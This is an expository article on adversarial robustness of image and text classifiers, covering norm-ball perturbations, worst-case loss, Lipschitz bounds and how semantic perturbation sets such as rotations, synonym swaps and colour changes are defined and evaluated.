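# Semantic perturbation sets in adversarial robustness, and Lipschitz bounds on worst-case loss

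## Adversarial examples, norm balls and the two losses

Adversarial robustness is the part of machine learning that studies how models behave when someone alters their inputs on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the model handles correctly, but that the model gets wrong. Measuring robustness requires a definition of "slightly". Most of the field uses a geometric definition, which treats the input as a list of numbers and allows the adversary any change that keeps the new list within a fixed distance of the old one. The alternative is a semantic definition, which allows any input that means the same thing for the task at hand. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a ten-degree rotation, and a paraphrase of a hostile film review is still hostile, although most of the pixel values or words may be different.

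### Classifiers and their losses

A classifier takes an input x and returns one score for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the network computes raw scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts "cat".

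A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the scores f(x) fit the correct label y. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over a test set is the error rate. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For example, if a model gives a picture probability 0.665 of being a cat and 0.245 of being a dog, the cross-entropy is about 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog. Training normally uses cross-entropy because it changes smoothly as the scores change, while the 0-1 loss does not. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can produce an arbitrarily large loss.

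The margin is the correct class's score minus the best competing score. In the example it is 1 if the picture shows a cat and −1 if it shows a dog. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) uses the margin to define a loss that lies between the other two. This margin loss is 0 when the margin is at least some threshold γ, rises linearly as the margin shrinks below γ, and reaches 1 when the margin is zero.

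### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. Such changes made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label various pictures "ostrich".

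Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples using only a linear model. Let a score be a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An adversary who may change each value by at most ε moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by εmn. The change in the score therefore grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values (three colour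 channels per pixel). If every weight has size 0.01, moving each value this way by 8/255, about 3% of its range, raises the score by 0.96. If the direction of each move is random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017.

The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to nonlinear networks and takes little compute. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and steps by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and changed its label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

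### Norms and norm balls

An L_p norm measures the size of a change v with entries v₁, …, vₙ:

‖v‖_p = (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p)

The L₂ norm is Euclidean length. As p grows, the Lₚ norm approaches the largest absolute value of any entry, which is the L∞ norm. Carlini and Wagner also use L₀, which counts the pixels that differ (it is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change doesn't change the count). The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε.

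The most common ball in image work has p = ∞ and ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the adversary can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. That gives 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10^3780 images, somewhat fewer if the original has values close to 0 or 255.

Balls in different norms contain different perturbations. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the L∞ distance is 0.031 and the L₂ distance is 1.74, far outside the commonly used L₂ ball of radius 0.5. A change of 0.5 to a single value stays inside that L₂ ball but is about sixteen times the L∞ limit.

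### Ordinary and worst-case loss

A perturbation set S(x) is the set of inputs that an adversary may substitute for x, and a norm ball is one example. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, informally describe a perturbation set as the set of examples that count as equivalent to x, a description that does not mention distance.

Once S(x) is fixed, a model has two average losses:

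ordinary loss = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

worst-case loss = E[max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)]

E stands for the average over inputs and their correct labels. In the worst-case loss, the adversary sees each input and replaces it with the most damaging member of S(x) before the loss is averaged. The label y stays the same, which makes sense only if every member of S(x) has the same label as x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the worst-case loss the training objective, and most later work on defences starts from their formulation.

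A toy case with two classes and three inputs shows how the two losses behave. The adversary may leave each input unchanged or replace it with either of two variants. The middle columns give the model's probability for the correct class, so anything under 0.5 is an error.

| Input | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Cross-entropy on original | Largest cross-entropy in S(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
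| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.916 | 1.609 |
| Average | | | | 0.459 | 1.108 |

The ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.459 and the worst-case cross-entropy loss is 1.108. The difference, 0.649, is the robustness gap. The gap can't be negative as long as S(x) contains x, because the adversary can always leave x unchanged.

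Under 0-1 loss, the model misclassifies only C before perturbation, for an ordinary loss of 1/3. The adversary makes it misclassify B too, for a worst-case loss of 2/3. A and C add nothing to this gap, because the model still classifies A correctly under perturbation and had already misclassified C, yet both add to the gap in cross-entropy. A statement about the gap is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the loss. Testing the model on all nine inputs with equal weight would give an average cross-entropy of 0.668, well below the worst case.

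Real gaps can be as large as the 0-1 loss allows. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard that reports robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the prediction stays correct throughout S(x). That is 1 minus the worst-case 0-1 loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with the 8/255 ball, RobustBench lists a normally trained network with 94.78% accuracy on the original images and 0.0% robust accuracy. Its ordinary loss is 0.05 and its worst-case loss is 1. (The leaderboard figures come from attacks, which can miss a damaging input, so a true worst-case loss may be higher than the listed one.)

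This result is unsurprising because standard training is designed to reduce the ordinary loss, not the worst-case loss, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. Adversarial training, which fits the model to the most damaging inputs an attack can find, changes the result a great deal. The top entry on the leaderboard reaches 93.68% ordinary and 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% and 74.97%.

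Wu and colleagues' model is better on both counts, but its gap is slightly larger (20.8 percentage points against 20.0). Another entry on the leaderboard has a gap of only 12.1 points, but it classifies just 44.73% of the original images correctly. A model that gave every image the same label would have no gap. The robustness gap measures how much the adversary can add to the loss, so it can help us choose between models only if we also know their ordinary loss.

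### Metrics, embeddings and Lipschitz constants

General claims about the gap require relating how far an input moves to how much the model's output changes. A metric d assigns every pair of inputs a distance that is zero only when the two are identical, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the total distance through a third input. The L_p distances with p ≥ 1 are all metrics.

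The distance between two inputs x and x′ can also be measured between their embeddings, the vectors φ(x) and φ(x′), instead of between their pixels. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) uses an embedding of images in which Euclidean distance equals LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference computed from a neural network's internal features. Embeddings are an obvious way to define a distance for text, which has no pixel values to subtract. However, two different inputs can map to the same vector, in which case the distance between them is zero and d is not strictly a metric. More seriously, as Goodfellow and colleagues recognized early on, if an imperceptible change can move an image to a quite different place in a network's feature space, then distance in that space is a flawed measure of how similar two images look.

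A function g has Lipschitz constant K if, for all x and x′,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′)

If a network's Lipschitz constant K is 4, moving an input by 0.05 changes the output by at most 0.2. A global constant holds for every pair of inputs, while a local one holds only near a particular input and is often much smaller, since a network may be steep in some places and nearly flat in others. A map with a constant below 1 brings inputs closer together, and its constant is called a contraction factor, κ. For example, halving every coordinate is a contraction with κ = 0.5.

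K depends on the distance metric as well as the function. The linear score from earlier, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, has K = 30.7 for L∞ distance and K = 0.55 for L₂ distance. Neither value alone determines whether the score is robust. That depends on K times the distance the adversary may move the input, which is 0.96 for the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 and 0.28 for the L₂ ball of radius 0.5.

If no score can change by more than Kε, the margin between the correct score and its closest rival shrinks by at most 2Kε, because the correct score may fall by Kε while the rival rises by the same amount. A prediction with a margin larger than 2Kε therefore keeps its label across the whole ball. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the condition for general L_p norms, with a factor of 2 for L∞ and √2 for L₂. A similar inequality holds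 for losses, under conditions on the loss.

### Why norm balls became the standard

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early and reasonable argument for norm balls. They pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Perturbation budgets have since grown to several times that size, but the reasoning is much the same. If ε is small enough, the correct label cannot change, so each altered image can keep the original's label without being labeled again.

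Norm balls are also convenient. A norm and a radius specify the set completely, and the set is easy to search. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes small gradient steps that raise the loss and projects the result back to the nearest point of S(x) after each one. For the L∞ ball, projection means clipping each value to within ε of its original value, which takes one line of code. Nobody can write down the projection for a set like "all images that show the same dog".

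Fixed budgets also make results comparable. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L₂ on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for L∞ on the larger images of ImageNet. The leaderboard can therefore compare the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues, which has 44.04% robust accuracy, with the current leader, which has 73.71%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses 8/255 by default.

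Few of the people who established the norm ball thought it captured sameness of content exactly. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly. Mądry and colleagues left richer notions of similarity to future research, and Goodfellow, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), described norm balls as a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win. Cases where the ball is a poor proxy are easy to find. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) observes that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any L_p metric.

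The definitions of both losses require only some set S(x), which need not be a norm ball. If membership in S(x) depends on meaning, how far can the worst-case loss exceed the ordinary loss?

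## What it means for a perturbation to preserve meaning

A semantic perturbation set should contain the inputs that have the same meaning as x, and a small L_p norm is a poor test of that. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows that closeness in L_p norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for images to look alike. Two images can look alike but be far apart in the norm, or be close in the norm but look different.

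### Why a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient

If the left half of a 32 by 32 image is black and the right half is white, shifting the image one pixel to the right turns one column of white pixels black, which changes 96 colour values. The L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L₂ distance is 9.8, about twenty times the usual radius of 0.5. Distances are also large for photographs. Sharif and colleagues report that two slightly rotated and shifted photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, were each at least 0.87 from the original in L∞ and at least 15.83 in L₂. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the resulting images fell inside the usual norm balls.

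Training on a norm ball may therefore give no protection against harmless-looking changes outside it. Rowe and colleagues tested a network trained to withstand L∞ changes of about 8/255, and it kept 53% accuracy under a strong attack of that kind. When the adversary could instead rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels, the network's accuracy was 18.5%, compared with 25.9% for an undefended network. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested DINOv2, a large general-purpose image model, on finding the best match for a picture among stored images. An adversary limited to one-pixel shifts could change the match for more than 37% of pictures.

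A small norm does not guarantee the same content either. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of erasing a few important edges, which is a small change in norm but can change what people see. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 online participants, each of whom labelled either original or altered images. In one study, a member of the team edited handwritten digits, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. Participants correctly labelled 95% of the untouched digits and 3% of the edited ones. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm altered the images to reduce their structural similarity to the originals while staying within a norm budget. Participants' accuracy fell from 93% to 57% at an L₂ distance of 6, and from 91% to 36% at an L∞ distance of 0.1. These budgets are twelve times and about three times the current CIFAR-10 standards,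 respectively, so the result does not carry over directly to perturbations of standard size.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used budgets that MNIST defences were meant to withstand. For each digit, their program found a close training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within the budget. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new label. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations succeeded, and with 0.4, 37% did. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand at 0.4, 88% took on a new label. With a budget of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so label changes at slightly smaller budgets are hardly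 surprising.

One MNIST defence came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, the model gives the original label everywhere in the 0.4 ball. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labellers' answers only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, they matched the labellers' answers 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the model keeps its answer when the digit has become a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance adversarial examples, and the familiar kind, where the model's answer changes but the correct label doesn't, sensitivity adversarial examples. Training against sensitivity examples increased vulnerability to invariance examples. Among the digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network's predictions matched the new label 33% of the time, and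 those of a network adversarially trained for that budget never did.

There is weaker evidence that perturbations within the standard CIFAR-10 ball change an image's meaning. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) attacked an adversarially trained network and inspected the resulting images. At 32/255, a ship had turned into an airplane. At 16/255, many images were ambiguous. At 8/255, the images still matched their labels, although some showed traces of another class. They checked only a few images by eye and acknowledge that they cannot rule out label changes in others. They suspect that ambiguous images harm training even when the label is still correct, because the model learns from a mixture of features. They therefore altered the attack used in training so that it erases less of the original class. This improved accuracy under a standard gradient attack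 but somewhat reduced accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images.

An L₂ radius cannot always separate changes that preserve an image's meaning from changes that alter it. In one photograph from Tramèr and colleagues, a change with an L₂ norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible, so any radius that includes the noise also includes the pineapple.

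A better distance might help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the reference labelling if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could store one example per class, label each new input by its nearest stored example, and never make a mistake. Conversely, anyone who had a perfect labelling could define an aligned distance as 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

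### Three criteria for preserved meaning

If distance does not settle whether x′ preserves the meaning of x, something else has to. Researchers use three criteria, often without saying which.

**Label preservation** requires x and x′ to have the same reference label, c(x′) = c(x), where c is the reference labelling. The definition of worst-case loss assumes this condition, but the condition alone is too weak, because a photograph of a different dog also has the label "dog". If S(x) contained every input with the same label as x, the adversary could replace any dog picture with one that the model misclassifies. A single mistake in each class would then bring the worst-case 0-1 loss to 1.

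**Judged equivalence** requires people to judge that x and x′ mean or show the same thing. This is closer to the everyday idea of a paraphrase, and it excludes replacing a photo of one dog with a photo of another. It is also harder to measure. Sharif and colleagues doubted that asking people directly how similar two images are would give useful answers, so they had separate groups label the original and the altered images. If the groups disagree, the images differ in content. If they agree, the images are probably similar, but the experiment has established only that the label is preserved.

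**Membership of a listed family** requires some permitted operation to turn x into x′. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), for example, allows a rotation followed by a shift, each within fixed limits. Experiments usually use this criterion because a program can check membership and search the family. However, the permitted operations do not always preserve meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined PWWS, an attack that swaps words for synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but only in the sense of pushing for something, so the swap does not suit "I highly recommend it". An automatic check of 26,600 PWWS replacements found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word and 75.4% belonged to a different sense.

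The criteria can come apart in several ways:

| Change | Same reference label? | Judged equivalent? | In the listed family? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog photograph rotated by 10 degrees (task: name the animal; list: rotations up to 30 degrees) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dog photograph replaced by one of another dog (same task and list) | Yes | No | No |
| Handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees (task: name the digit; list: all rotations) | No | No | Yes |
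| "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it" (task: sentiment; list: WordNet synonyms) | Probably | No | Yes |
| "Applicants must be over 18" becomes "Applicants must be at least 18" (task: may someone aged exactly 18 apply?; list: WordNet synonyms) | No | Often | No |

The last row shows that human judgement is not always the strictest criterion. Many readers would accept the second sentence as a paraphrase of the first, which it is for most purposes.

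### Exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball risk

When S(x) does contain inputs with a different correct label, there are two ways to score the model on them. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, compares them. Each risk is a probability over inputs x:

exact-in-the-ball risk = P[some x′ in S(x) has f(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

constant-in-the-ball risk = P[some x′ in S(x) has f(x′) ≠ c(x)]

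Under the exact version, the model must give x′ the correct label for x′, while under the constant version it must give x′ the correct label for x. Constant-in-the-ball risk is the worst-case 0-1 loss from the previous section. The two risks are equal if every x′ in S(x) has the same reference label as x, that is, if c(x′) = c(x).

They can disagree sharply when that condition fails. Suppose a vault should open only when two keys are both turned. The input records the state of each key, all four combinations are equally likely, and the adversary may change the state of one key. Compare a perfect classifier with one that always answers "shut":

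| Classifier | Ordinary error | Exact-in-the-ball risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Always "shut" | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The perfect classifier is right on every input, so its exact risk is zero. Its constant risk is high because its answer changes when it should. If both keys are turned and the adversary turns one back, the classifier correctly switches from "open" to "shut", but this counts as an error under the constant version. If only one key is turned and the adversary turns the other, the correct switch from "shut" to "open" also counts as an error. The adversary cannot cause an error only when neither key is turned. The classifier that always answers "shut" is wrong under the constant version only when both keys start out turned. Under the exact version it fails on three of the four inputs, because from each of them the adversary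 can reach or keep the state with both keys turned.

This is a special case of a result by Gourdeau, who proves that for any rule of the form "all of these bits must be 1", always answering 0 has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the rule itself when inputs are uniformly random and an adversary can flip one bit. As the ball grows to cover the whole input space, the classifier that minimizes constant-in-the-ball risk becomes a constant function, whereas the correct labelling still minimizes exact-in-the-ball risk.

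The certified MNIST model shows the same disagreement in practice. It has a proven constant-in-the-ball risk of at most 13% at a perturbation budget of 0.4, but it made many exact-in-the-ball errors when judged against human labels of the altered digits.

Exact-in-the-ball risk seems closer to what people want from a reliable classifier, but it requires knowing the correct label of every x′, including inputs that nobody has labelled. This can make robust learning from examples impossible. Suppose two bits always agree in the data and the correct label is one of them. A learner cannot tell which one from any number of examples, but an adversary who flips one bit creates inputs where the two bits imply different labels. Gourdeau extends this argument to show that, when the data may follow any distribution, random examples are not enough for exact-in-the-ball robust learning except in trivial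 cases. Constant-in-the-ball risk needs only the label of x, which a test set already includes. This is a good practical reason to prefer it, provided somebody has checked that labels do not change within S(x).

### Preservation depends on the task

The reference labelling depends on the task, so the same change can preserve meaning for one task and alter it for another. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, compare "I am happy" with "I am sad". The two sentences have the same label if the task is to identify sentence structure, but opposite labels if it is to classify sentiment. Similarly, changing a tomato in an image from green to red preserves its label if the task is to name vegetables, but not if it is to decide which tomatoes are ripe.

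Sun and colleagues conclude that no single distance between sentences can suit every task. A radius that allows replacing "happy" with "sad" is too large for sentiment analysis, but one that excludes this change omits a legitimate test of a model that identifies structure. Word embeddings have this problem because they usually place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" do. This closeness gives some information about grammar and topic but may give very little about sentiment.

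For some inputs, a task has no correct label. Sun and colleagues mention classifying the sentiment of a random string of letters and digits, and deciding whether an image of pure noise shows a dog or a cat. Tramèr and colleagues handle such cases by adding a "garbage" class to the reference labelling, and inputs in that class do not count as invariance adversarial examples. A perturbation set needs a similar rule, because an adversary who may turn a review into gibberish can easily cause errors that don't show how well the model classifies reviews.

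### Equivalence and closeness

Having the same reference label is an equivalence relation, so it divides the inputs into disjoint groups. If the perturbation set S(x) is defined as the group containing x, then every input in that group has the same perturbation set, and a system could map them all to one representative before classifying.

Closeness lacks transitivity. If the semantic distance from x to x′ is at most r, and so is the distance from x′ to x″, the distance from x to x″ may be as large as 2r. Over n steps it may reach nr. Consider a film review that calls the pacing:

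unhurried → leisurely → slow → sluggish → tedious

A chain of words can lead from "unhurried" to "tedious" with each word a near-synonym of the next, and most readers would accept any single replacement as a paraphrase. But "the pacing is unhurried" can be praise, and "the pacing is tedious" is a complaint. If the first sentence is labeled positive and the last negative, at least one replacement along the chain must change the label, even though it only swaps one near-synonym for another. Readers may disagree about which replacement that is.

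So a fixed radius large enough to allow each step in such a chain cannot be safe everywhere. The same applies to images. A computer can fade a 3 into a 5 in steps too small to see, but some step must still change the label. A radius that is safe for inputs far from any change of label can be too large for inputs near one. Sharif and colleagues consider setting a separate radius for each image, but point out that this would require either a principled way to compute it or human feedback on every image.

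Attacks on text can move along these chains. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes an earlier attack that replaces words one at a time and looks for neighbours of the text as altered so far. It can replace the same word repeatedly, so "unhurried" could become "tedious" even though each replacement passes the closeness test. The paper instead fixes the allowed replacements for each position once, based on the original sentence. This prevents drift at any one position, but small changes at several positions can still add up, as when an adversary slightly weakens every word of praise in a review.

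### Does language need its own notion of robustness?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that language research borrowed its notion of robustness from image research, and that the notion does not fit language. In its most direct form, this notion requires the model's answer to stay the same throughout a norm ball around each word's embedding. Most vectors in such a ball do not correspond to any word, so a model may handle every real word nearby correctly and still fail the test because of a vector that nobody could type.

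Restricting the ball to vectors of real words removes this difficulty but leaves two others. Replacing words one for one can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but not into "an enjoyable thriller", so it excludes most paraphrases. And because embeddings may put "good" near "bad", some replacements within the ball change the correct answer.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose linguistic rules in place of balls. A rule takes a text and generates a set of new texts that exhibit some phenomenon, such as negation or sarcasm. An idealized judge, called an oracle, rejects any text on which the task makes no sense, such as a risotto recipe offered as a film review. A model is semantically robust to the rule if its average performance on the generated texts is no more than a small amount τ below its usual performance.

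Semantic robustness differs from worst-case loss over a meaning-preserving set because it averages over the generated texts instead of taking the maximum, and because it lets a rule change the label. The negation rule, for example, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and the model must then recognize the new text as negative. Semantic robustness would therefore penalize a model that ignored the word "not". It resembles exact-in-the-ball risk in allowing the label to change.

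Their experiments support the claim that the older notion misses a lot. Small networks with about 90% accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences scored between 40% and 48% on generated negations, where guessing would give about 50%. Training with interval bound propagation, a method that makes a model's answers provably stable within a ball, left fully connected networks at about 40% on negation and raised convolutional networks from 38% to at most 50%. BERT, a larger language model with extensive pre-training, reached 79% without any robust training. These models are old and mostly tiny, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that stability under small embedding changes and competence with negation are different properties.

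One objection to a loosely defined set is that it cannot be tested. Worst-case loss is a maximum over S(x), and nobody can compute or bound a maximum over "all texts that mean the same" without a way to decide which texts those are. A defender can dismiss a damaging example by denying that it is a paraphrase, and a failed attack shows little because it is unclear how much of the set the search covered. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* raises a similar objection to the attack that drifts from word to word, which has a "hard-to-define attack surface".

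La Malfa and Kwiatkowska concede that their notion is harder to implement, and their own tests rely on listed families. They write sentence templates with slots for a genre, an intensifier and an adjective, fill the slots from word lists, and fix each template's label in advance. This produces a definite set of texts that anyone can retest, but it again raises the question of whether the list is right. For example, one template generates "This horror movie is not extremely bad" and labels it positive, though many readers would consider it faint praise at best.

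The reply is therefore an argument against leaving the set vague, but it does not justify relying on word-for-word replacement. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska show that word replacement is one possible linguistic rule, so a tester can start with it and add richer rules, as long as each one generates a definite set. Human readers then have to check samples of the output, which Sharif and colleagues also recommend for images. Without that check, a measured worst-case loss mixes the model's mistakes with mistakes in the set. PWWS succeeded on 57% of the news articles in the test that Chiang and Lee examined, but three-quarters of its replacements had the wrong sense, so it is hard to know how many of those successes reveal a fault in the classifier.

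## How semantic perturbation sets are specified for images

A precise definition of "shows the same thing" may leave out images that keep their meaning, which makes the measured worst-case loss too low, or include images whose correct label has changed, which makes the loss too high. Researchers have defined perturbation sets for images by listing transformations, by replacing the L_p norm with another distance, and by training a network to generate the permitted images.

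### Explicit transformations

A transformation φ takes an image x and parameters θ and returns a new image. If Θ is the range of permitted parameters, the perturbation set is

S(x) = {φ(x, θ) : θ in Θ}

The limits apply to θ, so pixel values may change by any amount.

Take a rotation by an angle ω followed by a shift of a pixels across and b pixels down. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* measures positions from the centre of the image and moves the pixel at (u, v) to

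u′ = u cos ω − v sin ω + a

v′ = u sin ω + v cos ω + b

On 32 by 32 images, the angle can be up to 30 degrees either way and each shift up to 3 pixels, about 10% of the width. A rotation of ω = 30° with shifts of a = 3 and b = −3 moves the pixel at (10, 0) to (11.7, 2.0). Moved pixels rarely land exactly on the grid, so the program blends neighbouring pixels to get each new value. The same transformation moves the pixel at (15, 15), near a corner, to (8.5, 17.5), outside the frame. It also leaves other parts of the frame empty, and the program fills them with black.

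This set is infinite but has only three parameters, so a grid covers it reasonably well. A grid with 31 angles, two degrees apart, and five shifts along each axis gives 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 images. The table shows the accuracy of normally trained networks under different ways of searching the set.

| Data | Original images | One random member | Worst of 10 random members | Gradient search | Full grid |
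| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation set with three parameters produces a robustness gap of almost 90 percentage points in 0-1 loss. Gradient search, the usual method for norm balls, does worse on this set than trying ten random perturbations, because the loss has many low local maxima as the angle and shift vary, and gradient steps get stuck at them.

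Someone has to choose the transformations and their ranges by hand. In these experiments, the researchers set the limits by judgement, to keep the images visually similar. Rotation cuts off corners, so the errors might have come from missing content. To check, the researchers added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame and trained new networks on the bordered images. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6% on the grid, so cropping does not explain the errors. However, networks trained with black filling lost a lot of accuracy when reflections of the image filled the gaps instead, and vice versa, so the definition of S(x) has to include how the gaps are filled.

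A brightness change needs only one parameter, a factor c that multiplies every pixel value and might range from 0.8 to 1.2. A hue change also needs only one, an angle φ that is added to each pixel's hue, which is its colour's angle on the colour wheel. As with the tomatoes earlier, the safe range of φ depends on the task.

Testing each transformation separately can understate the worst case. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy over the grid is 66.2% with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone, and 2.8% with both. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) proves that combining a brightness change with separate changes to each pixel can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, suppose the adversary may change brightness by up to 20% and then change each pixel separately by up to 0.05. A grey value of 0.5 can reach 0.6 through brightness alone, 0.55 through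 the separate change alone, and 0.65 through both. With these limits, the combined set contains such images as long as some pixel is brighter than 0.25.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses a much more flexible transformation that moves every pixel separately. A flow field gives, for each pixel in the new image, the offset to the point in the original that supplies its value. A 32 by 32 image needs 1,024 offsets, or 2,048 numbers, which is far too many to search on a grid, so the attack uses gradients. Because an arbitrary flow field could scramble the picture, the attack adds a penalty that grows when neighbouring pixels move by different amounts, which keeps the distortion smooth. The attack succeeded on about 99% of attempts against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

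A penalty discourages rough distortions but does not rule out any distortion, so it does not define a set S(x), and the worst-case loss has no definite value. The penalty is also zero whenever all pixels move by the same amount, however far. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) avoids the first problem by maximizing the loss over a fixed set of permitted flow fields, which fits the formula for S(x) above.

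Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, changes colours in a similarly flexible way, by applying a single function from colours to colours to every pixel. Pixels with the same colour in the original still match afterwards, which helps preserve edges and shading even when the colours change considerably. The attack strictly limits how far the function can move a colour along each of three colour axes, and uses a penalty to encourage it to move similar colours in similar ways. The choice of axes affects the result. With the usual red, green and blue axes, one altered photograph had conspicuous bright green patches. The attack produced a more realistic image in CIELUV, a colour space in which Euclidean distance roughly matches perceived difference. ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%.

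Explicit transformations make it clear what the adversary may do, but they miss every harmless change that nobody listed, such as a new background or camera angle. Long lists are also hard to search. For example, adding 31 brightness levels to the rotation grid raises the number of images to check from 775 to 24,025.

### Balls in a perceptual distance

A distance that tracks human perception could cover many kinds of change with a single limit. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, the perceptual measure mentioned earlier, and define

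S(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ r}

To compute d, a program runs both images through an image network and records the activations in each layer. At each position, it rescales the activations to a vector of length 1. For example, if a position has two activations, 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do 6 and 8. The distance therefore ignores any change that scales all activations at a position equally. The program then divides each layer's rescaled activations by the square root of the layer's number of positions, joins all the layers into one vector, and takes the Euclidean distance between the two images' vectors.

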